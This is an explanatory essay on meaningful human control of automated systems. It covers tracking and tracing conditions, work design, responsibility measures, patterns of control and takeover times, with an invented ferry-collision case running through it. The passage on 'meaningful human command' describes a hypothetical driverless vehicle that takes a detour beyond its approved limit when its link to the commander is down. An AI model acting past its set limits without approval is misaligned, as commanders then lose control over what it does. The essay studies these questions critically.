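In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the behaviours a newly licensed European driver would need at each of the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. They used Rasmussen's division into skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. They took the skills from a European list for driving tests, the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving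 courses.

| | Level 0: the driver does everything | Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver supervises | Level 3: the car drives itself in set conditions, and the driver takes over on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 | 43 to 114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 | 66 to 250 |
| Knowledge-based behaviours | 65 | 81 | 34 to 81 |

Partial automation removes a few skills but adds 16 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour, because the driver must supervise the system and understand which tasks it is handling and which are left to the driver. At level 3, the number of skills the driver needs depends on where the car can drive itself. If it can do so only in traffic jams, the driver still needs everything required at level 2. If it can do so almost anywhere, the driver's remaining skills are mostly for preparation, such as checking the oil and the tyres. But a level 3 driver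 must take over when the system signals, and may then need all 128 skills after long periods of using only 43.

Heikoop and colleagues conclude that current levels of automation do not satisfy the tracking condition, because a level 3 system requires more of drivers than they can intend, let alone perform. Their numbers do not fully support this conclusion, because in the 2018 account the relevant reasons need not be the driver's. A car could track the reasons of its designers and of lawmakers even if its driver was out of practice. The numbers are better evidence for their conclusion about tracing. As automation increases, the person who understands the system is more likely to be a designer or control room operator than before, and less likely to be the driver.

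The numbers are rough because checking the oil counts as much as an emergency stop, and because the researchers had to infer what a driver would need where they had no research to rely on. They also did not test the framework on drivers. The method is still useful as an exercise. A ferry designer could list everything an operator must do in a takeover and note when that operator last did each task. If the operator last did a task during training two years ago, the company should schedule practice or stop counting on the operator for it.

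### A map of everyone who influences the system

Calvert tried to bring these strands together in nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions, and a third is the distinction between proximal and distal influence. The others are to consider the whole system, to use the theory to judge existing systems as well as design new ones, to keep updating both machines and people, to involve those affected, to make clear how people and machines share control, and to build in redundancy. Calvert added redundancy to the theory because a single failure can be catastrophic in safety-critical work.

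The accompanying framework is a map with three zones. The inner zone contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle zone contains the designers, the people who train users, and the system's operating environment. The outer zone contains government, regulators and society. To fill in the map, a designer identifies the parts of the system, lists the people and machines close to its operation and then those further away, and finally checks the tracing and tracking conditions.

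The map also shows how the people and the technology at the centre improve. Users and some software learn from experience, while designers and trainers can make deliberate changes through software updates and courses. Drawing these routes for the ferry company would show that the supplier could change the classifier, but the company had no route for telling the operator about the change. A designer who noticed this could require a briefing for operators on each update before it goes live.

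The framework is weaker on whether the system behaves as people want. Calvert acknowledges that the tracking condition is harder to capture and leaves the details to the technical design of each system. A company could fill in the whole map correctly and still buy a classifier that detects huskies by the absence of snow instead of by the features of the dog.

### Who decides which reasons are relevant?

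The tracking condition depends heavily on the word "relevant", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open. They require only that the reasons be human. Critics can fairly object that a company could meet the condition by declaring its managers' reasons the relevant ones.

The examples use "relevant" in two ways, which makes the problem worse. The commander's unlawful reasons count as relevant because the commander has them and acts on them. A driver's personal reading of the traffic rules may not count, even if the driver would like the car to follow it. In the first example, "relevant" seems to describe the reasons of whoever is using the system, and in the second it describes the reasons that ought to guide the system. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also aims to resolve an ambiguity in the debate before applying the framework further.

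Defenders can reply that no theory of control could settle by itself which reasons should guide a ferry, because that is a moral and political question, and the answer will differ for a weapon, a car and a care robot. The theory at least requires designers to state their answer, so that others can dispute it. The reply has merit, since traffic law shows that societies can settle such questions in detail, but it is much less helpful where no law exists. A company that chooses the relevant reasons for itself should not present the result as proof that society is in control.

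### What is the control for?

Davidovic and Robbins raise a different objection, that the phrase "meaningful human control" covers several purposes. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that Robbins examines each of the phrase's three words separately and finds no universally accepted definition.

People have wanted meaningful human control for several reasons from the start. Opponents of autonomous weapons argued that the machines would kill the wrong people, that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, and that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. These concerns call for different remedies, since a more accurate weapon would address the first concern but not the second. Later writers also differ on the purpose of control. Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control by its ability to prevent accidents, Veluwenkamp describes it as a way to avoid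 responsibility gaps, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues want it to do both.

The Delft researchers reply that safety and responsibility support each other. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that where responsibility is unclear, people may be less able, motivated and willing to prevent harm. The tracing condition is therefore meant to ensure that someone can act before an accident, as well as to identify who is responsible afterwards. Their claim about how people behave is plausible, but it needs evidence from workplaces. The two aims can also compete for money. An automatic stop might prevent more collisions than a better record of who approved what, but the record would make it easier to tell who was responsible.

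The reply does not help with the objection in principle, because under the 2018 account a future weapon could choose its targets and still be under meaningful human control, which some opponents of these weapons reject. They and the Delft philosophers could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. A company that uses the phrase "meaningful human control" should therefore say which purpose it has in mind, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its measures have worked.

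### Can anyone measure it?

The tracking and tracing conditions are harder to measure than a stopping distance, because tracking concerns what a system would do in other situations and tracing concerns what people understand.

Part of the tracking condition can still be tested. A tester can change one fact and keep everything else the same, for example by showing the classifier the same stretch of water with and without a kayak, then repeating this in low sun. The tester can also change a reason, such as a speed limit, and check whether the ferry's behaviour changes with it. Such tests would have caught the classifier that relied on snow. They cannot cover every situation, so passing them is evidence, but not proof, that a system tracks reasons.

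For the tracing condition, Calvert describes a method that he and his colleagues developed for automated cars, which scores how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply it to engineering cases to find missing links. A score is useful for comparing two designs, but it needs careful reading because two people who each have half of the required understanding are not equivalent to one person who has all of it, as the example of the programmers and commanders shows.

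Nobody in this group claims to know what score would be enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree and leave the question of how much is needed to a detailed study of each case. For now, a designer can use the conditions to find weaknesses and compare options, but a regulator could not use them to decide whether a system passes.

### The ferry case, one condition at a time

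Almost anyone would accept that the kayaker's safety was a relevant reason, and if it was, the ferry failed the tracking condition. The software responded to the kayak by sounding the alarm, but for the next 60 seconds the ferry kept its course and speed, as it would have in open water. One accident alone does not show that a system fails to track a reason, because the condition concerns a range of situations. But this failure would recur whenever the alarm left a time budget of 50 seconds and the operator needed 60, because the ferry would reach the kayak before anyone's reasons could affect it. The ferry did closely track the company's wish for punctual crossings with few staff.

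An automatic stop would meet the condition, because the ferry would then respond to the kayaker's safety without waiting for the operator.

Whether the tracing condition was met depends on how the company divided its responsibilities. The operator probably expected to answer for the ferries but did not know their stopping distances or that the classifier had changed, and had no easy way to find out. The supplier knew about the classifier but may not have known that one person was watching three ferries. If one manager received the supplier's notice, chose the staffing and knew that they would answer for both, the condition was met, because being in a position to understand is enough. That manager would then bear much of the responsibility for the collision. If the notice went to a technician and someone else decided the staffing, the condition was not met, as with the programmers and commanders.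 The company could fix this by appointing one person to approve every software change and staffing level, giving that person the test results, and telling them plainly that they will answer for what the ferries do.

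## Control that matches the responsibility people carry

Managers and operators who answer for what the ferries do need the power to change it. Specialists in work design, who study how companies structure jobs, base their account of control on this match between responsibility and power. Gudela Grote, a work psychologist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, starts from the premise that people stay responsible for a technical system however much of it engineers automate, so they need to be in control of it. In *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) write that this control requires operators to be able to understand, predict and influence an automated process.

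An operator can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. The stop button gave the ferry operator some influence, but without a display of stopping distances, the operator could not predict whether the ferry would stop in time. An operator who could see everything would understand the ferry but have no influence over it if the software could refuse their commands.

### When operators cannot have control

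Grote doubts that operators can always have this much control. She partly blames designers, because those who regard people as risk factors tend to build systems that turn them into risk factors. Some systems have also become too complex for anyone to master fully.

She proposes that designers assume from the start that some of the technology is beyond control, and tell operators where those limits lie. Responsibility for what happens beyond the limits would then pass from the operators to the designers, the organisations that run the system and the regulators that permit it. The ferry company might state, for example, that its operators are not responsible for collisions with objects that the sensors detect too late for an ordinary person to react. The company would then have to slow the ferries down, improve the sensors or openly accept the risk as its own.

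A company could abuse this proposal by declaring its system partly uncontrollable and running it anyway. Grote wants regulators and the public to take part in decisions about such systems, but this would help only if they could refuse to allow them. Accepting blame also does not give a company control. Making the right party pay compensation does not itself protect a kayaker, although a company that expects to pay has more reason to fix the ferry.

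### Fitts's list and complementary allocation

Grote's account affects function allocation. Fitts's list, which he wrote for a report on air traffic control, compares people and machines roughly as follows:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to signals |
| Recognising patterns | Applying force smoothly and precisely |
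| Improvising | Repeating routine tasks |
| Recalling relevant facts after a long time | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Drawing general conclusions from cases | Calculating and applying rules |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many things at once |

Some of the list's entries are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns well. Grote and colleagues have a more basic objection that would apply even to an updated list. As Bainbridge pointed out, people may be unable to supervise a machine that does what they are too slow or inaccurate to do themselves.

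They also reject two other common ways of dividing work. One gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, and tends to leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as lost know-how. The other is the leftover principle, which Bainbridge criticised, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. With all three methods, nobody sets out to create a job that a person can do well.

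Grote and colleagues prefer complementary function allocation. They assume people and machines have different kinds of strengths, and look for a division of work in which the two together achieve what neither could alone. People need skill and motivation to do their part, so the designer has to plan for both.

Suppose the ferry classifier identifies objects more accurately than operators do on average. A designer looking for complementary strengths might still have the software slow the ferry early and prompt the operator to identify the object whenever the classifier's confidence is low. This would combine the software's constant monitoring with the operator's knowledge of how people in small boats behave. The operator would also identify enough objects each day to stay good at it. A designer who only compared scores would leave identification to the classifier and tell the operator to watch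 for mistakes.

### The KOMPASS method

KOMPASS, a Swiss method for analysing and designing automated work, turns complementary allocation into criteria on three levels:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Person and machine | Process transparency, dynamic coupling, decision authority, flexibility |
| One person's job | Task completeness, planning and decision-making, communication, learning and development, variety, transparency of the work flow, influence over working conditions, flexible timing |
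| The whole work system | Task completeness, independence, fit between the need and the opportunity to deal with disturbances, workers with several skills, autonomy of groups, superiors who manage the group's boundaries |

The criteria for person and machine come from theories of control. Process transparency means that the ferry operator can follow what a ferry is doing and why. Dynamic coupling concerns how far the software dictates when and how the operator must act, and whether the operator can reduce that dependence. Decision authority is about who decides, for example, whether to stop. Flexibility is about whether people can change the division of authority as conditions change.

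The second level follows from the idea that people stay competent and motivated when their tasks are complete, so that they plan the work, carry it out and check the result. Watching three ferries for alarms is only part of a task. An operator who also planned the day's crossings, reviewed near misses and helped set the alarm limits would have a more complete one.

The third level goes back to studies of British coal mines that the Tavistock Institute began around 1950. Before mechanisation, small groups whose members could do several jobs shared responsibility for a stretch of coal across three shifts, and the mine paid them for the total amount of coal. The new machinery brought larger, specialised shift groups. The mine paid each group for its own task, and a deputy coordinated them. When something went wrong in one task, the workers affected had neither the skills nor the incentive to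 sort it out with the others, and productivity fell. Designers in this tradition therefore want people to be able to deal with a disturbance where it starts. In the shore centre, the changed classifier was such a disturbance, and the operators could not deal with it because they did not know about it.

A KOMPASS project has four phases. The company first organises the project, and experts then analyse the existing work using the criteria. In the third phase, the design team examines its own assumptions, such as whether it sees operators as a resource or a risk. In the fourth, the team derives requirements for the new system. The people whose work will change take part, because ready-made principles imposed from outside can provoke strong resistance.

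Grote and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives too little help with the connections between tasks, so they combine it with a Dutch method that redesigns the organisation as a whole. The method is also based on the view that people are capable of self-determination and development, which a company focused on cost may not share. In *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, Černetič and Blatnik extended the method beyond its original setting to evaluate a system for delivering parts to a maker of electricity meters. This is evidence that the criteria are usable, but showing that they improve control would require comparing accidents or takeovers before and after a redesign.

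### Five requirements that an engineer can check

Vague demands for human control are difficult to build into a machine. In the debate on autonomous weapons, one proposal required that operators have "sufficient time for deliberation". Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, describe a German system that defends vehicles against incoming missiles and reacts in less than 400 milliseconds, which leaves no time to deliberate. For slower weapons, each manufacturer could decide what "sufficient" meant, and an unscrupulous one could satisfy the wording while ignoring its purpose. Canellas and Haga also point out that nobody has a systematic way to certify a weapon against such a rule.

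They propose using the engineering language of function allocation instead. Its five requirements come from a review of the research by Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, and apply equally to ferries:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all of its functions together.
3. People and machines can carry out the allocation with reasonable teamwork.
4. The allocation supports the work as conditions change.
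5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

The ferry operator might meet the first requirement for each ferry separately but fail the second when two alarms sound at once. If engineers had already finished the software when the company chose three ferries per operator to fit its budget, the company also failed the fifth requirement.

Engineers can assess how work is divided between people and automation by several measures, including workload, interruptions and mismatches between authority and responsibility. Authority means performing a function, and responsibility means answering for its outcome. Canellas and Haga give the example of airliners, where the crew is responsible for a safe flight while the autopilot has authority over many of the actions that keep it safe. Pritchett and her colleagues modelled several ways to divide work in the cockpit, counted the mismatches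 in each, and ran simulations to compare the pilots' workload.

For the ferries, the same count could cover five functions that affect whether a ferry hits a kayak: choosing the route, detecting obstacles, stopping in an emergency, accepting software updates and setting the number of ferries per operator. If the company holds the operator accountable for collisions, the operator answers for the results of all five but has authority over only the route and the emergency stop, which makes three mismatches. The count gives every mismatch the same weight, so it is better for finding problems than for ranking designs.

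The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has objected to this kind of precision in a related debate, arguing that fine distinctions between kinds of autonomy may help developers but are unnecessary in a legal document. Canellas and Haga reply that designers eventually need regulations in technical terms, and that loose wording could permit weapons with only "a façade of human control", whose operators would answer for actions they could not control. When they applied two proposed definitions of meaningful human control, they found that the definitions would make every class of autonomous weapon in American policy illegal, because they reserve the decision to engage a target for people. Technical language made this consequence visible, but whether to accept it is still a moral and political question.

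### Signallers, traffic controllers and their software

What operators need depends heavily on the physical process, as the example of railways shows. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork*, the work psychologist Michèle Rieth describes automatic route setting, which sets train routes using data that staff entered in advance. It usually lets trains through in the order they arrive and has no access to data on current delays, so signallers have to step in when that order makes no sense. If data are missing or equipment fails, the signals stay at stop and the trains wait until a signaller deals with the problem.

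A stationary train is generally safe, so signallers have time to act on their responsibility. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent safe state, and Rieth suggests this is partly why automation in air traffic control leaves more of the action to people. A ferry is in between, because it can stop but may drift or be in another vessel's way. The automation is not fully transparent to signallers, and Rieth recommends showing them more clearly what it will do next.

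She also describes a tool that works out the order in which aircraft should land. Some controllers resented it because it took over the creative part of their work and left them to check its answers, which took time. Rieth suggests letting controllers use it in heavy traffic and do the sequencing themselves in quiet periods to stay in practice. This would meet the KOMPASS criterion of flexibility. But quiet periods offer little practice in handling heavy traffic, so controllers might still struggle if the tool failed at the busiest time.

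A European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic aims to give people a more active part in running AI. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one large AI system with many small ones, called primitives, that people can understand and direct. A railway controller would set priorities and strategy, and each primitive would do one limited job.

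To find suitable jobs, researchers interview or observe controllers and break their work into goals, tasks and subtasks. They then start with the smallest subtasks and rate each as low, medium or high on three criteria: how clear its purpose is, how easily people can follow the way it reaches a result, and how sensible its size is. If a subtask fails, they try the next level up. Selecting the best rerouting strategy is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. Identifying the trains that a blockage will affect during a given period is better because the inputs and the rule are easy to state.

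Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. Each primitive might be easy to understand on its own, but dozens together might not be, especially during a major disruption. Their criteria cover hidden side effects and mental overload, but only a trial with controllers could show whether these problems occur. A single large system might also find better routes than a controller directing simple tools. A railway would then have to decide how much delay to accept to keep its staff in control.

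In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, from the same project, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should settle what people will do before anyone draws a screen, because a good interface cannot make up for an impossible role. Their method rates each proposed AI function by whether people will still use their knowledge and learn from experience. In an invented example, a heating company considers letting AI analyse data from past projects. This function fails because staff would no longer gain the understanding they need to check the results. Using AI to list evidence for and against the staff's own proposals passes.

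Many employers seem to let automation make decisions and leave people to carry them out. Niehaus, Hartwig and Rosen (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, found that a substantial part of automation worked this way in a large survey of German workers. The survey did not find a consistent effect on workers' wellbeing, even when the researchers took account of how much autonomy people felt they had. It therefore supports the worry about control better than the claim that automated decisions make workers unhappy.

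### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

When people lose control of a system, one risk is a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly take the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this gap in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict or control what they will do after training. Philosophers who accept the tracing condition try to prevent such gaps.

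The opposite error is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, common accounts blamed the operators, although the control room did not show them everything happening in the plant.

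A crash in Tempe, Arizona, has become a standard test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
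| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises the danger and starts a one-second pause |
| 0.2 seconds before | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Several of Uber's decisions contributed to this sequence. Its software did not allow for people walking across the road away from a crossing, and it discarded an object's earlier path whenever it reclassified the object. Engineers had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road.

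The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

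Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She had working brakes, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had given her a monotonous job, removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse, and relied on her as the last defence against faults in its software. She was the only person criminally punished for a failure that the company had helped to cause. The case therefore supports a moderate version of Elish's argument.

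The public may make the same mistake as the law. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink reports simulation studies in which people still held drivers responsible even when they knew the drivers could not reasonably have prevented the accident. The article also describes the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in 2019, when his Tesla drove under a truck's trailer ten seconds after he switched on its autopilot. Abbink argues that a driver without enough time to take back control cannot be responsible for the accident. Ten seconds is long enough to look at the road, so whether Banner had enough time depends on when the truck became a visible danger.

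### Measuring a person's share

Engineers could more easily avoid such mismatches if they could measure how much an operator contributes. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility (the duties someone must answer for) from causal responsibility (their actual contribution to what happens). An operator may have full role responsibility but little causal responsibility because they lack authority, cannot understand the system, or take actions that rarely change the outcome.

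Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If an action has two possible values with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share of responsibility is

R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final action or outcome and Y is everything the automation contributes, including its advice. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows Y. If the automation's advice always predicts what happens, nothing remains and the person's share is 0. If the advice gives no clue to what happens, the share is 1.

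Suppose software advises an operator either to stop a ferry or to continue, each half of the time. The operator departs from the advice in 10% of cases, equally often in both directions. The two final actions are still equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice faces a remaining uncertainty of

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 0.47. If the operator departs from the advice 1% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08. An operator who approves everything has a share of 0, regardless of their job description.

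Douer and Meyer find that the share is often low even when designers give people major functions. They conclude that a general policy of keeping a person "in the loop" is misleading, because a person can be in the loop without affecting anything. Their model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that the analyst knows all the probabilities, and it ignores how long people take to act. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model and describes the work as a proof of concept and an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

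The share is also an average over many events, so it cannot show how much one operator contributed to one accident. An older measure for single events gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's choice decisive. Suppose three managers voted unanimously to assign three ferries to each operator. One manager's vote would have been decisive only if one of the others had voted differently, so N is 1 and each manager's responsibility is one half. Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for design because it leaves out chance and needs a known set of actions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers three more measures for past events, two of them for a single interaction.

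### Would random disobedience count as control?

An operator could raise their share by ignoring the advice at random. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and compare three operators:

| Operator | Departs from advice | Correct actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Never | 90% | 0 |
| Expert | Only when the software is wrong, 10% of cases | 100% | 0.47 |
| Random | In 10% of cases, chosen by chance | 82% | 0.47 |

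The random operator is correct 82% of the time, either by following good advice (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or by rejecting bad advice (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). They do worse than the operator who always obeys, but their share is the same as the expert's. An operator who tossed a coin every time would have a share of 1. The share would be 0 for an operator who always did the opposite of the advice, because every action could be predicted from the advice.

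Douer and Meyer claim only that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, so this objection does not refute them. It would if the share were supposed to measure good control. Under their weaker claim, the random operator affects the outcome and is to blame for the extra mistakes, but is not necessarily in control in any useful sense. A designer could report the share together with the number of correct actions, which would separate the expert from the random operator.

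Low scores also need careful interpretation. If software is wrong in only 1% of cases and an expert catches every error, the expert's share is 0.08, even though those interventions may prevent every collision. The measure gives no extra weight to actions that save lives. It also can't distinguish an operator who carefully checks every recommendation and agrees from one who approves them all without checking. A company should treat a share close to 0 as a reason to investigate, for example by giving the operator some wrong advice in a simulator. If the operator accepts that too, the company has good evidence that their approval adds nothing.

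### What the ferry operator should answer for

On the work-design view, the company gave the ferry operator more responsibility than control. The operator did not know about the new classifier, could not predict where the ferry would stop, and had too little time to have any real influence with the stop button. If the operator always needed 60 seconds in such cases, the ferry would hit the kayak whether or not anyone pressed the button, and the operator's causal share in the outcome would be 0.

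Responsibility for the collision should therefore move to the people who could have changed those conditions. The company chose the staffing and the display, and it failed to pass on the supplier's notice. The supplier told the company about the change to the classifier, so its share of responsibility depends on whether it clearly explained what the change might do. The operator is still responsible for the morning's route, to the extent that the company provided the information needed to judge it. The operator would also be responsible for a delay caused by watching television.

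The company can match control to responsibility by giving operators more control or less responsibility. To increase control, it could give them better information and the authority to hand over a ferry or refuse a third one when they are overloaded. If it keeps the present arrangement, it should state in writing that the operator is not responsible for collisions that leave less time than an ordinary operator needs to respond, and name the manager who is.

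## Does control require someone who can step in at the time?

The manager responsible for an automated ferry may be asleep at home when it meets a kayak, and the accounts disagree about whether that manager can still be in control. Johnsen and Park want people to stay engaged and able to intervene, so a ferry that nobody can stop in time does not meet their standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept prior control, so on their account someone who understood the ferry and set its stopping rule last month may control what it does today. Some designers also rely on prior control, including Lundberg and colleagues in their drone traffic system.

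### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns for how people can control a machine. The paper is about military systems, but what each pattern requires of people would also apply in a shore centre.

| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they must be able to do | Example |
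|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person gives commands that take effect at once | Keep an accurate picture of the situation, including who could be harmed | A soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team gives the commands | Combine partial pictures into a complete one | The pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and analyst of a Reaper drone |
| Prior | Someone gives precise instructions hours or days ahead | Anticipate every situation that matters morally | The Harpy, a weapon that searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and then attacks it |
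| Goal-based | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipate situations and predict how the machine will act in them | A navigation system that plans a route to a destination |
| Teaming | People and machines coordinate when necessary and otherwise work separately | Have good reason to trust the machine, and stay ready to join in | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

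Prior control is useful when the radio link is unreliable, when a signal would reveal the machine's position, when events move too fast for people, or when there are too many machines to supervise. It works only if the environment is predictable. In an example from Van Diggelen and colleagues, a person programs a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone then flies low over a funeral procession, the person has lost control, because they never considered that possibility.

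This test makes control depend partly on luck. Someone who programs the route without asking about funerals would be in control on a quiet day but not on the day of a burial, even though they did the same thing both times. A better test would be whether they had good grounds for expecting an empty road, such as a call to the village that morning.

Goal-based control also requires people to understand how the machine turns goals into actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply this requirement to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about fictional drones that find and kill people by recognising their faces. They conclude that an operator probably could not predict how such a drone would respond to bystanders, lookalikes or a half-hidden face, and so would not have meaningful control.

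They advise designers to choose the simplest pattern unless they have a compelling reason not to, because the later patterns need more complex technology and make it harder to say who is responsible. But the choice is difficult in a harbour, because the 50 seconds available in the ferry case favour prior control, while the unpredictability of kayakers favours having a person on watch.

Teaming could combine the advantages of both, but van Diggelen and colleagues say it is "not yet feasible", because even the most sophisticated AI shows only elementary team behaviour. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo are more hopeful in *Human control of AI systems* (2024). They argue that supervisors lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and cannot easily redistribute tasks when circumstances change. In their view, AI models that take instructions in ordinary language let people and machines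 share the work more flexibly. Their criticisms of supervision are well founded but don't establish that teaming would work better. Language models have also changed since both papers appeared, so a ferry company would have to test current ones before relying on either judgement.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command" for military robots. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows machines whose main advantage is speed. Many armies already use mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, although they accept that a machine cannot trust its commander in return.

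In their invented example, a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3% and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but the link is down, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

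Under this arrangement, the commander still sets the purpose and answers for the result, but can no longer be sure that the vehicle will keep to a limit when the link fails. The detour got the soldier to surgery, and Hepworth and colleagues treat it as a success, but they wrote the story so that the vehicle judged the situation correctly. A vehicle that misjudged the battlefield could use the same freedom to drive towards the enemy.

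The commander could have kept more control by deciding beforehand what the vehicle should do without a link, for example by allowing detours of up to 10%. This would be prior control, and it is close to what Devitt meant when she introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 and proposed directives modelled on the ones patients write about their future medical care.

### How quickly people take over

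Most of the evidence on stepping in comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the mean takeover times from 129 studies. The means averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. Age had no consistent effect.

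A short average time does not mean most people would be safe. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang pointed out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among these slow cases. The analysis also measured only time, not how well people drove afterwards.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. The driver has then only begun to deal with the problem. In one experiment it lists, by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds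 in heavy traffic, where the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds. If the times in heavy traffic followed a normal distribution, about one driver in six would have needed more than 4.7 seconds. Real takeover times usually have a longer tail of slow responses, so a designer who plans for the average will leave some drivers without enough time.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this driver will need to take over in this situation and add a buffer, rather than use a fixed time budget. Takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, but they get worse if it becomes much too long, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing, and the driver will still have too little time if the car's sensors detect the hazard too late.

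Most of the experiments begin with a request to take over, so the automation has already detected that it needs help. On real roads, drivers who supervise partial automation often take over without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the automation's disengagement. These drivers can catch errors that the automation misses, but a reaction time measured from an alarm does not show how often they will.

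The remote ferry operator also has to find the right vessel on a screen before doing anything, and the connection adds a delay. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies that run or develop self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. The delay between vehicle and operator varied across the companies, and the office concluded that each was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. An NTSB investigation of an incident involving the driverless taxi company Waymo casts doubt on this, so a person who steps in from a distance can also cause an accident.

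### How many ferries can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this number from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it once it needs attention. The number of vehicles is

N = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Each cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and each vehicle occupies the operator for one interaction time per cycle. The formula gives the number of interactions that fit into one cycle.

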